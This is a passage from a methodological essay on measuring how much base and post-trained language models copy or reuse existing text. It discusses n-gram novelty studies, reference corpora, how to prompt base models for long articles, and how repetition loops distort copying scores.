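| Task | Unseen five-grams, reference texts | Unseen five-grams, base | Unseen five-grams, instruct | Quality, base | Quality, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
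| Children's stories | 0.359 | 0.374 | 0.422 | 0.766 | 0.852 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.358 | 0.413 | 0.705 | 0.394 | 0.617 |
| Tool use | 0.601 | 0.520 | 0.559 | 0.458 | 0.620 |

The instruct model also had more unseen n-grams than the base model at lengths of four and six in all three tasks. The agreement across tasks is reassuring, but the differences are small except in poetry, and the paper doesn't test their significance. It only tests how the combined score for originality and quality compares with that of the reference texts.

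The poetry result is the largest and probably the least relevant to long-form writing. One of the sample lines, "Not proof enough such object", contains one five-gram, so its score can only be 0 or 1. A line of four words contains none, and the paper doesn't explain how such lines were scored. If they counted as zero, a model that wrote shorter lines would look less original.

Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pair of base and aligned models. In October 2025 they retitled the paper *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* and added the newer OLMo 2 models. The first version reported that post-training improved both originality and quality. The revised abstract still reports that post-training makes outputs more novel, but attributes this to better quality. It links higher originality to a better base model of the same size,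 comparing OLMo 2 7B with OLMo 7B. The rise in unseen n-grams may therefore not be typical of post-training.

### Differences that could reverse the result

The prompts could have pushed the two results in opposite directions. If Lu and colleagues' base models received only an instruction, they may have produced odd text that matched little on the web. Padmakumar and colleagues' base model had five examples to imitate, which kept it closer to the task and perhaps to familiar wording. For the children's stories, the examples came from a dataset that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written in words that a three- or four-year-old would know. The base model was therefore imitating the simple prose of assistants, and its share of unseen five-grams (0.374) was close to that of the dataset's stories (0.359).

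Another of their experiments gives some idea of how much the examples matter. When they gave the base model five unusually novel examples instead of random ones, its share of unseen six-grams changed as follows:

| Task | Base, random examples | Base, novel examples | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 0.619 | 0.616 | 0.680 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.569 | 0.614 | 0.866 |
| Tool use | 0.747 | 0.760 | 0.781 |

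Better examples closed more than a third of the gap in tool use, about 15% of it in poetry and none of it in the stories, so the choice of examples doesn't account for most of the difference. But the experiment can't show how the base model would have written with no examples, and the comparison with Lu and colleagues depends on that.

Differences in sampling are unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree, and may have made the disagreement smaller. Top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens, and base models usually give those tokens more probability than post-trained models do. Lu and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, which should have removed more unusual wording from the base models' text, but those models still scored as more original. Padmakumar and colleagues mention no cut-off, which should have favoured their base model, but it scored as less original.

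Lu and colleagues also varied ChatGPT's top-p value and prompt wording, including instructions to be bold and creative. Neither significantly affected its Creativity Index (p = 0.23 for both). A base model could be much more sensitive to these changes.

The task could matter too. An assistant's adult fiction may contain many stock phrases about pounding hearts and held breaths, while its stories for small children use different ones. Post-training could make the adult fiction more conventional without affecting the children's stories in the same way. Text length seems less important as an explanation because both measures are shares of the text, though they are noisier for short texts. None of these texts is long enough to show what happens over a full article.

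The measures could also produce the disagreement. Suppose one 20-word passage contains only one matched run, of 11 words, and another consists of three separate matched runs of 7, 7 and 6 words, with no match longer than 7 words.

| Measure | One run of 11 | Runs of 7, 7 and 6 | Which looks more original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen five-grams | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 | One run of 11 |
| Creativity Index | 4.15 | 5.30 | Runs of 7, 7 and 6 |

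Lu and colleagues' index gives extra weight to long runs of matching words because they meet more of the minimum lengths at which it counts matches. If a post-trained model used fewer but longer matched phrases than its base model, it could score as more original on Padmakumar and colleagues' measure and less original on Lu and colleagues'. Padmakumar and colleagues looked only at n-grams of four to six words, so their results wouldn't show an increase in matches of eight or ten words.

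### The reference corpus

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest a different explanation in a footnote. They searched the model's training data, whereas Lu and colleagues searched a large collection of web text.

Changing the corpus changes the scores. The researchers measured the same reference texts against Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus of about three trillion tokens, and against the Pile, which is about a ninth the size.

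| Reference texts | Unseen five-grams, Dolma | Unseen five-grams, the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 0.359 | 0.523 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.358 | 0.511 |
| Tool use | 0.601 | 0.748 |

The choice of corpus changed these scores by about 0.15, which is three to four times the difference between the two OLMo models on stories and tool use. Scores from different corpora are therefore not comparable.

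However, a different corpus reverses the comparison between two models only if it affects them unequally. Let u_b and u_p be the base and post-trained models' shares of unseen n-grams in one corpus, and let m_b and m_p be how much each share falls when the researcher switches to another. Then:

new gap = (u_p − u_b) + (m_b − m_p)

Suppose the base model scores 0.50 and the post-trained model 0.40 against the first corpus. If switching to the second corpus lowers both scores by 0.15, the post-trained model still scores 0.10 lower. For the post-trained model to score higher, the base model's score has to fall by over 0.10 more than the post-trained model's.

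Padmakumar and colleagues included OLMo's fine-tuning and preference data in their corpus, which can only add matches. Most of the extra matches should be in the instruct model's output, since only the instruct model trained on that data. This should have made it look less original, but it still scored higher on originality than the base model.

The remaining possible explanation is the difference between the two pretraining collections. For this to explain the disagreement, OLMo's base model would have to use many phrases that occur in Dolma but not in RedPajama, and the instruct model would have to use far fewer of them. This could happen if the base model stayed closer to particular documents in Dolma. But both collections contain huge amounts of web text, and a run of five common words in one will usually occur in the other. The choice of reference corpus therefore seems unlikely to explain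 the whole disagreement, although nobody has published a direct test. RedPajama's size is also unclear, because Lu and colleagues give it as 900 million documents in the main text and 100 billion in the appendix.

Davydov and colleagues' research on SmolLM, a family of small open models, fits the suggestion better. They measured how close each output was in meaning to the nearest passages in the pretraining data, and used human writing to calibrate what counted as novel. By this measure, the instruction-tuned models were more novel than the base models. Both studies that compared outputs with the models' training data found more novelty after post-training, while the study that used general web text found less.

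The SmolLM result has another possible explanation. Davydov and colleagues compared outputs with the pretraining data, so an answer that closely resembled a fine-tuning example could still look novel if the pretraining data contained nothing similar. Their measure compares meaning rather than wording, so it can't show whether the instruct models used more or fewer stock phrases.

### Stock wording without a reward for copying

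If Lu and colleagues are right that overlap rises, the reason may be that labellers prefer prose that sounds fluent and familiar, and familiar phrases are the ones that already occur in many documents. Labellers don't check a story's phrases against the web, so the rise doesn't have to mean that training rewarded copying.

The formula for ideal preference training shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the reward for a draft rises with the log of its probability under the starting model, so that r(x, y) = c · log ρ(y|x), where c is a positive number. Substituting this into the formula gives:

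π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x)^(1 + c/β)

When c equals β, training squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, a starting model might write drafts that differ only in how they describe a frightened character, using "her heart pounding in her chest" 40% of the time and each of sixty rarer phrasings 1% of the time. Squaring gives 0.16 for the stock phrase and 0.006 for the others combined, so the trained model uses the stock phrase about 96% of the time. Matches with web text rise sharply even though the reward did not depend on whether a phrase was on the web.

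Real rewards are more complicated, but there is evidence of this kind of concentration. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that when a model trained with human feedback answered the same prompt many times, long identical spans of text recurred across its answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that post-trained models also produce less varied outputs in general. Repeated wording adds to corpus overlap only when it already appeared in existing text, because a model could also invent a phrase and use it in every answer.

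Lu and colleagues' test of GPT-4 shows that texts can overlap without either one copying the other. RedPajama's data ended two years before GPT-4's training data did, so it would have missed many phrases GPT-4 could have learned. The researchers instead had three open models continue 150,000 sentences from RedPajama and used the output as the reference corpus. Against this corpus, human-written novels had a Creativity Index 30.3% higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4 can't have copied from texts generated for the study, so its extra matches must reflect wording that the models had in common.

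It isn't clear whether post-training caused that common wording. Lu and colleagues describe the three open models as instruction-tuned, but the appendix names base versions for two of them. The experiment does show why a recent web corpus is a risky reference. It will contain pages that people wrote with assistants, and phrases an assistant uses often will match those pages even if it wasn't trained on them.

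Another of Lu and colleagues' results is harder to explain with scattered clichés. They looked for the smallest set of web documents that matched at least half of a text's words, counting close paraphrases as well as exact matches. The average was 13.4 documents for machine-written novels and 41.2 for human-written ones. Models may stay closer to particular documents, although a single long piece of genre fiction could also contain many of the same stock phrases. The comparison was between models and people, so it doesn't show whether post-training made the matches more concentrated.

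### A crossed experiment

The two studies differ in so many ways that repeating either one wouldn't settle the disagreement. An experiment would have to change one condition at a time. OLMo 2 would be a good model for this because Team OLMo (2025) names the data for pretraining and each post-training stage, and provides base and instruct versions in three sizes. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) already used part of this design, comparing story continuations from four OLMo 32B checkpoints with matched human stories. It studied themes, emotion and style, and its texts could be a starting point for measuring overlap.

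The experiment could work like this:

1. Use three checkpoints of the same model: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the model after DPO. The difference between the last two isolates preference training.
2. Give every checkpoint the same 100 openings from recent adult novels and 100 from children's stories.
3. Have each checkpoint write from each opening twice, once with a plain instruction and once with five worked examples. Both prompts should be identical for all three checkpoints.
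4. Use the same sampling settings and output length throughout.
5. Score every text with both the Creativity Index and the share of unseen n-grams, against three reference corpora: RedPajama, the model's pretraining data, and the pretraining data with the fine-tuning and preference data added.

This would produce 1,200 texts with six scores each. The researchers could change the corpus or the measure without generating new texts, so they could test Padmakumar and colleagues' suggestion on the same ones. If DPO increases overlap with RedPajama but reduces overlap with the model's own training data, the suggestion is right. If the direction depends on whether the prompt contained examples, the disagreement comes mainly from how the studies got their base models to write. If it depends on the measure, the lengths of the matches would show why.

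The researchers could also test for stock wording by having each checkpoint write ten versions from some of the openings. They would mark the matched phrases that recur across versions or across openings, then recount the overlap without them. If the increase after DPO disappears, stock phrases probably caused it. If it remains, they would need to look more closely at the documents that contain the other matches.

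With 200-word texts, the experiment would resolve the disagreement between the two studies but provide little evidence about articles. Outputs of 1,500 words or more would make it more useful, provided the base model could stay on task for that long.

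## Getting comparable long-form writing from base models

A base model asked for an article may not write one. Suppose its prompt contains the thirty-page report on the city's buses, followed by this line:

> Write a 2,000-word article based on the report above.

A post-trained model responds to this as a request, while a base model continues the document. On the web, a line like this usually belongs to a school assignment or an advert for freelance work, so a likely continuation is "Use at least three quotations and submit your draft by Friday", perhaps followed by another assignment about the trams. The model may also stop after a sentence, because many assignments are that short. If it starts an article, it may drift to another city's buses by the fourth paragraph.

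Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) list similar failures with ordinary questions in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Base models repeated the question, added background to it, made up new ones, or answered incoherently.

These failures distort any count of copying. A list of invented assignments shares almost no wording with the bus report, while a model that restarts the report copies nearly all of it. In both cases, comparing the base model with the post-trained model mostly shows which one did the task.

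### Openings and document frames

One remedy is to start the article and let the model continue it:

> The number 9 used to leave Harbour Street every eight minutes. One wet Tuesday last month, I waited fifty.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* used this method. The researchers gave each model the first 500 words of human-written texts from many genres and compared its continuations with the rest of the originals. The base models continued the text, but the post-trained models tended to answer questions in it, summarise it or rate it, so the researchers instructed them to "continue the text in the same manner and style" and write at least 5,000 words. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human style in English. But its instruct version had an extra instruction as well as different weights, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

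An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests why a good opening helps so much. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the answer so far. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models differed most near the start of an answer. However, the base model always had the chat model's text to follow, so it never had to recover from its own mistakes. If it wrote 2,000 words on its own, the result could be quite different from the chat model's writing.

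The opening also gives the model text to copy. If it comes from a published work, the model may recite what follows, as the Llama base models did with *Alice*. The benchmark's English texts may also have been in the training data. No continuation reproduced the original exactly, but a continuation could still contain several copied sentences. Having a person write a new opening for the experiment avoids this problem. An opening written by the post-trained model would introduce an assistant's phrasing into both models' articles.

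A document frame gives the model less wording to follow:

> Why the number 9 never comes
> By Dana Holt, transport correspondent
> 14 March 2025

The report can go above the title, under a heading such as "Background document". The frame leaves the article's style up to the model, but it also prompts the model to add other text found on news pages, such as photo credits, newsletter adverts and readers' comments. That text occurs on so many websites that it would raise corpus overlap without being part of the article. The name of a real columnist could also raise overlap by prompting phrases the model has memorised from their work. The news articles in Grusky and colleagues' collection average 659 words, so a base model that imitates a typical news story will stop well short of 2,000. A frame that looks like a magazine feature should work better.

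### Worked examples

Worked examples show the base model the whole task:

> Report: [a report on the city's parks]
> Article: [an article based on that report]
> Report: [the bus report]
> Article:

Lin and colleagues developed a well-known version called URIAL, which puts a 1,011-token prefix before the user's question. The prefix contains a general description of an assistant and three example questions with answers. They wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly restatement of the question, a numbered list where suitable and a short summary. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers at 4.22 out of 5 with this prompt and 3.05 without examples. The official chat version scored 4.10.

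Later tests were less favourable. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, a set of questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. With URIAL, the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 6.95 on the opening questions, while the instruct model scored 8.27. The researchers also changed the examples to see which parts mattered:

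| Examples given to the Llama 3.1 8B base model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25 |
| Three questions without answers | 4.48 |
| Three answers without questions | 6.83 |
| Three questions with the wrong answers | 5.69 |
| Three questions with the right answers | 6.95 |

The answers alone helped almost as much as the complete examples, which suggests that the model mainly picks up a style of answering. This is a problem for comparisons of copying because if the examples sound like ChatGPT, the base model will imitate an assistant, and its stock phrases may come from the prompt. Examples by human writers avoid this, but both models should receive them so that they have the same style to imitate.

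Examples also show the model how much to copy. If the article about the parks takes whole sentences from its report, the base model may do the same with the report on buses. It can also reuse phrases from the parks article.

The length of the examples matters too. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B wrote an average of 87 words after plain, brief examples and 200 after URIAL's examples. To get 2,000-word articles, a researcher would probably need examples of about that length. If a thirty-page report has 12,000 words, three such reports with their articles add 42,000 words to the prompt. Shorter reports would save space, but they wouldn't show the model how to select material from a long report.

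URIAL's settings are also unsuitable for research on copying. Lin and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.15, as Zhao and colleagues point out. This kind of penalty directly discourages copying because it makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared, usually including those in the prompt.

### Chat templates and plain completion

A researcher could instead give the base model exactly what the assistant receives, with the report and the request inside the chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes trying this with Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The output was gibberish, which would score as highly original on most measures of copying. The researchers attribute it to the base model's inability to interpret the template's special tokens. They switched to a plain prompt that began "Answer the following question" and acknowledge that their comparison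 no longer separates the effect of post-training from that of the template.

The templates can also contain text of their own. Among those reproduced in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024), the Qwen2.5 template includes the line "You are a helpful assistant", and the Llama 3.1 template includes two dates. Such text can change a model's style a great deal. When the benchmark's researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo a long system prompt taken from ChatGPT instead of their short one, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own under the short prompt.

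Plain labels such as "Request" and "Article" keep some of the chat format's structure without the unfamiliar tokens. They are a compromise, because neither model was trained on exactly that layout.

The opposite approach is to run the post-trained model in plain completion mode, with the same document frame as the base model and no template:

> Background document: [the bus report]
> Why the number 9 never comes
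> By Dana Holt, transport correspondent

Both models then have identical prompts, but post-training mostly uses templated text, so the format is unfamiliar to the post-trained model. It may write worse than usual, or finish the article and then offer to revise it. Its copying rate without the template may also differ from the rate that users of the assistant see.

The benchmark includes a rough example of how much the mode can affect style. GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode had also been through preference training, so it wasn't a base model. Its press and academic texts were close in style to the chat version's, but its fiction was clearly different. OpenAI may not have used identical weights for the two, so the mode may not be the only cause of the difference.

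### Separating the prompt from the weights

Khalil and Mourad's work on factual recall shows how to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the prompt. Their main comparison changed both at once, but they also ran the tuned model on the base model's completion prompt. That prompt gave several finished sentences, such as one stating the area of Lake Victoria, followed by an unfinished sentence about another place.

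In a preliminary test with 100 questions about area, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B was right 88% of the time. The tuned version was right 59% of the time through the chat interface and 58% with the completion prompt. The gap between the usual two conditions therefore splits into a part for the weights and a part for the prompt:

0.59 − 0.88 = (0.58 − 0.88) + (0.59 − 0.58) = −0.30 + 0.01

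Almost all of the loss in this test came from the tuned weights. In the full system, which covered six kinds of fact, the weights accounted for 0.085 of the 0.116 difference. The rest can't be attributed to the prompt alone, because the chat system also selected and checked its answers differently. The loss from the tuned weights was 0.085 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B.

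These answers were numbers and names, so the results say little about articles. The design is still useful, but it has a gap because Khalil and Mourad didn't test the base model with a chat template. A full two-by-two design runs both models with both kinds of prompt:

| | Document prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | How the model writes after pretraining, in a format that suits it | Whether the template changes the base model's writing or makes it fail |
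| Post-trained model | What post-training changed, when the prompt stays the same | How the assistant writes for its users |

The report, any worked examples and the requested length should be the same in all four conditions. If the template's special tokens make the base model produce gibberish, that result shows only that the template failed, and researchers can add a condition in which both models receive plain labels instead.

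Suppose the experiment gives these average shares of copied words:

| | Document prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 18% |
| Post-trained model | 22% | 40% |

Copying doubles from 20% to 40% in the usual comparison, between the base model with a document prompt and the post-trained model with its template. The other two results show that neither the new weights nor the template has much effect alone, so the increase depends on the two together. This would fit a behavior the model learned for answering users. A comparison using only document prompts would have missed the increase.

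If the post-trained model instead copied 40% with both prompts and the base model copied 20% with both, post-training would have changed the model's writing regardless of format. If both models copied 20% with the document prompt and 40% with the template, the format would be the cause. If all four figures were about the same, that would point to pretraining or the architecture.

### Checking that the model did the task

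None of these figures mean much unless the outputs are articles. *The Last Fingerprint* is a useful example because its texts are longer than most. The instruct models in its main test were given the prompt "Write a 1000-word essay about [topic]." The paper doesn't give the prompt used for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, or report whether anyone checked that its outputs were essays. The base model's ten outputs averaged 819 words and the instruct model's averaged 924, so the base model at least kept writing. It also produced 28 headings, lists and other formatting features, while the instruct model produced five. The extra formatting could be a habit from pretraining, as the paper suggests, or some of the outputs could have been lists of essay topics or study notes.

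Three checks would help to settle such questions:

- Task completion: the output is a continuous article of roughly the requested length, with an ending. If the base model finishes and begins another article, the researchers cut the text at that point, using a rule they chose in advance.
- Topic: a reader who doesn't know which model wrote the article can tell that it is about this city's buses, including in the last few paragraphs.
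- Source use: the article contains enough facts from a list that the researchers drew up beforehand, such as the fall in ridership in 2019.

The check for source use has to accept facts in any wording, because articles that copied would be more likely to pass a check for the report's exact phrases. It also helps to have each model write some articles without the report. If those contain just as many of the listed facts, the facts in the other articles may also come from the model's training rather than the report.

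Failed outputs create a dilemma. Keeping them makes the base model look original, but removing them can distort the comparison too. Suppose each model writes 100 articles, and only 3% of the words in the failed ones are copied:

| | Articles that pass | Copying in those that pass | Copying in all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 25% | 10% |
| Post-trained model | 95 | 20% | 19% |

The post-trained model copies about twice as much as the base model across all outputs, but the base model copies more among outputs that pass. The base model's 30 passing outputs are an unusual group, however. They may come from the easiest reports, or copying may have kept the model on topic, in which case selecting outputs that pass also selects for copying.

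For *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 70B for four-line poems on everyday topics and kept sampling until they had 20 poems of the right length from each model for each topic. They don't report how many attempts this took. Readers then compared five randomly chosen poems per model on four of the topics. The base model wrote the poem readers judged most original on each topic, but never the one they judged most pleasant.

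West and Potts also prompted the models differently. They gave the base model the instruction alone, sometimes reworded to sound less like a command, and gave the post-trained models theirs in a chat template. The template for Llama's instruct model described the model as an expert at following instructions.

Requiring four lines is a mild filter that probably didn't affect the readers' judgements much, but requiring 2,000 coherent words about a particular report could exclude most of a base model's attempts. The readers' judgements of originality also don't measure copying. One of the winning base-model poems begins "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power", which sounds like a pastiche of much older verse.

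A study of articles should give both models the same number of attempts and report how many passed. It should show copying with and without the failed attempts, and compare the models on the reports for which both produced an acceptable article. This last comparison is fairer, but it covers only the easier reports.

Better still, researchers can improve the base model's prompt until most of its articles pass. They should do this on a separate set of reports and choose the prompt by its pass rate, without looking at the copying scores. Khalil and Mourad chose each model's best wording using the same 100 questions on which they reported its accuracy. They note that this makes the reported accuracy slightly too high and favours models whose results vary more with the wording.

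### Assistant text in pretraining data

A recent base model may have learned AI assistants' habits before any post-training, because people have posted a lot of text written by assistants online and some developers include instructions paired with answers in the pretraining data. Even when well prompted, such a model may not show what pretraining on human writing alone produces.

The benchmark's researchers compare OpenAI's davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of radioactive fallout. They consider the model relatively free of other models' outputs, but say that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on them. The suspicion is reasonable, but they didn't search the training data to test it.

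The evidence is firmer for OLMo 2, because its data is public. The last stage of its pretraining includes FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. Most of FLAN's answers are short and plain, so it probably taught the model more about following instructions than about writing like a chat assistant. Even so, the base model has already seen instruction data, so comparing it with the instruct version can't capture the full effect of such data.

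A model's behaviour is weaker evidence. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, base models followed instructions fairly well without any examples, with scores of 6.25 for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.52 for Mistral 7B. They could have learned this from instruction data or from the questions and answers in forums and textbooks. Qwen3's failure with its own chat template suggests that the base model hadn't learned that template, but its training data could still have included many AI assistants' answers from ordinary web pages.

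This makes equal copying harder to interpret. If a base model and its post-trained version describe frightened characters with the phrase "her heart pounding in her chest" equally often, that would normally point to pretraining. But if the base model learned the phrase from stories that people generated with ChatGPT, the original cause could be the preference training of a different model.

Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a base model whose training data predates ChatGPT, such as Pythia. But Pythia writes much worse than current models, so fewer of its long articles would pass the checks. With a newer open model such as OLMo 2, researchers could search the pretraining data for phrases that both the base and post-trained versions reuse, and see whether they come mainly from pages older than ChatGPT.

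## Repetition loops in base models

A base model can begin an article well and still get stuck in a repetition loop. For example, halfway through an article on a city's buses, it might start repeating a sentence about the winter timetable and continue until it reaches the length limit. If that sentence came from the source report, every repetition adds to the count of copied words, even though the model took only one sentence from the source.

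### How a loop starts and sustains itself

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more likely. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random ones.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect one token at a time. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used a 750-million-parameter model trained only on Wikipedia articles. When a sentence had already appeared once, over 90% of its tokens were more probable the second time. The tokens' average probability kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. Sentences of random words showed the effect too, but the probability of ordinary sentences, which was higher to begin with,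 rose faster and reached a higher level.

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues report a rate of 0.02% in the Wikipedia collection, so their model had few loops to imitate. It had probably learned a more general rule that whatever followed a phrase once will follow it again. This rule works well for names and set phrases, and induction heads are one way for a network to apply it.

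That explains the second repetition better than the first. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a loop can begin in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Suppose the training examples move on to the right next step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. A model that can't tell which of five possible steps is right will give each of them about 14%. Restating the fact still has 30%, so a model that always picks the most likely option will restate it every time. Something similar could happen in an article, because there are many ways to write a new sentence and only one way to repeat the last one exactly.

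Leaving a loop is a separate problem. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that the text is completely predictable for as long as the loop lasts. The chance of one more full copy of an L-token sentence is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities:

Q = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L

If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.95, the chance of another copy is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the loop will probably end soon. At 0.999 the chance is 98%, and the model will write about 50 more copies on average. With top-p sampling at 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only one the model can choose, so even the loop at 0.95 can't end unless a token's probability falls below 0.9.

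Chen and Wang tested this on eleven instruction-tuned models by feeding them sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times in a row. With a top-p of 0.9, the models had no chance of leaving the loop over the last ten repetitions for 71% to 100% of the passages. Without top-p, they still had some chance of leaving it for every passage. Because Chen and Wang supplied the repetitions, these figures measure how hard it is to leave a loop, not how often models enter one.

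### Loop rates from GPT-2 to reasoning models

The early studies all used base models and short outputs. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens, and counted an output as a loop if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens occurring at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token, 73.66% of the outputs ended in a loop. With top-p sampling at 0.95, 0.36% did, close to the 0.28% for human text.

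In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) measured the share of four-word runs that had already occurred in the same continuation. For 100-token continuations, the share was 44.2% for a model they had trained on Wikipedia, using greedy decoding, and 0.6% for human text. One continuation of a passage about an aircraft consisted almost entirely of "We're going to crash." Xu and colleagues used nearly the same set-up and also got 44.2% with greedy decoding, but only 1.4% with a top-p of 0.9. The same weights can therefore produce many loops or very few, depending on the sampling.

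Recent figures come mostly from post-trained models. Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics and counted a loop when the same 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Harder problems caused more loops. Another model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

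Under default sampling settings, loops are less common in ordinary prose than in structured text, such as lists or data records. Chen and Wang found them in none of Qwen3-4B's responses to prose prompts and 7% of Llama 3.1 8B's. For structured text, the rates were 21% for Qwen and 16% for Llama. Larger commercial models can loop too. *LZ Penalty* (2025) includes a screenshot of Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck in a loop inside a coding tool, but describes such failures as uncommon.

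Rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies define a loop the same way. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a Qwen model rebuilt to read and write bytes instead of tokens. It found repeated 8-grams in 46% of one version's answers, but only 4–6% met a stricter criterion that required a loop or a whole repeated sentence. Small samples also make rates unreliable. The original Qwen model repeated itself in 2 of 10 long Chinese outputs, but in none of 3 on another try. If the true rate were 20%, three outputs in a row would have no repetition about half the time.

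The software that runs a model can affect looping as much as the weights do. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B fell into loops in 13% of episodes with one inference program and in under 1% with another. A researcher who runs the base model and the post-trained version with different programs could mistake a difference caused by the software for an effect of post-training.

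### What a loop does to a copying score

Suppose a base model writes 1,000 words about the buses:

- 500 words are original.
- 100 words are copied from the report, in five separate sentences of 20 words.
- The other 400 words are a sixth 20-word sentence from the report, repeated 20 times.

A program that counts every copied word finds 100 + 400 = 500, so the copied share is 50%. If the program counts the looped sentence only once, in both the copied words and the total, the share is 120/620, or about 19%. The model copied six sentences from the report, which is noticeable but far less than half an article.

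The same loop affects other measures differently. Density, which averages the length of the copied fragment each word belongs to, is (25 × 20²)/1,000 = 10 with the whole loop and (6 × 20²)/620 ≈ 3.9 with the sentence counted once. The longest common span is 20 words either way. Self-repetition, the share of four-word runs that are repeated, rises most clearly, from zero to about 38% if nothing else in the article recurs.

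A repetition loop can raise or lower corpus overlap. Suppose an article has 400 words in the loop and 600 outside it, and 60 of those 600 match web text, an overlap of 10%. If the looped sentence comes from an unpublished report and has no match on the web, overlap for the whole article falls to 6%, so the article looks more original than its intact part. If the looped sentence is a stock phrase that does match web text, overlap rises to 46%.

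A few loops can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose 20 of a base model's 100 articles look like the example, and the other 80 copy 15% of their words. The average is 22%. A post-trained model that never loops and copies 16% would seem to copy less, although the two models use about the same amount of their source. Counting each loop once lowers the base model's average to about 16% as well.

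### Handling looped outputs

Counting each distinct span once keeps every article in the comparison. The repeated words must be subtracted from both the total and the copied count, or the example's score would be 120/1,000 = 12%, which is too low. However, this method treats deliberate repetition as a loop. If an article quoted the mayor's slogan in its opening and again at the end, the count would leave out the second use. Restricting the rule to back-to-back repetitions avoids this. The corrected score also doesn't show how badly the model failed, because a sentence repeated twice and one repeated 200 times count the same, so the loop rate needs to appear beside it.

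Another remedy is to measure only the text before the loop. In the example, cutting before the first copy of the looped sentence leaves 100 copied words out of 600, or 17%, and cutting after the first copy gives the same 19% as before. It isn't always obvious where a loop begins. In one of Pipis and colleagues' examples, the model first derived the same fact several times in different words, and only later repeated one statement exactly. Welleck and colleagues show a milder case, in which most of a sentence recurs but the details change, so that a basketball player "was named" to one team after another on different dates in early 2012.

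Cutting the base model's article where it starts to loop also means comparing different parts of the two models' articles. If the loop starts after 400 words, only the introduction remains, while the post-trained model's article still includes the middle and the end. Copying may be more common in some parts than in others, so it is fairer to cut both models' articles on that report at the same word count.

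Researchers can instead drop looped outputs and report how many there were. This is simple, but it selects for articles that went well, as filters for task completion also do. It may also bias measurements of copying. Xu and colleagues found that sentences with a high initial probability reinforce themselves faster, and a sentence that is already in the prompt is likely to have a high probability. Articles that copy from the report may therefore loop more often, so dropping the looped ones would remove some of the articles that copy the most and make the base model look more original than it is.

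Repetition penalties prevent some loops, but they change the text that the study measures. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that a penalty of at least 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases, but considered penalties unreliable because they can damage unrelated output. A stricter method, n-gram blocking, prevents any sequence of n tokens from occurring twice. Welleck and colleagues point out that it also removes repetition that people would naturally use. For example, an article about the "Harbour Street bus depot" needs to repeat that name.

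Standard penalties may not end the loop. Chen and Wang show that a fixed penalty only raises the probability the repeated token needs before top-p removes every alternative. With a top-p of 0.9, subtracting 2 from the repeated token's score raises that threshold from 0.9 to at most 0.985, so a loop whose tokens have probabilities of 0.99 never ends.

DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", is a newer penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage. At its default settings, it subtracts this amount from the score of a token that would extend a match of m tokens, once m is at least 2:

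penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(m − 2)

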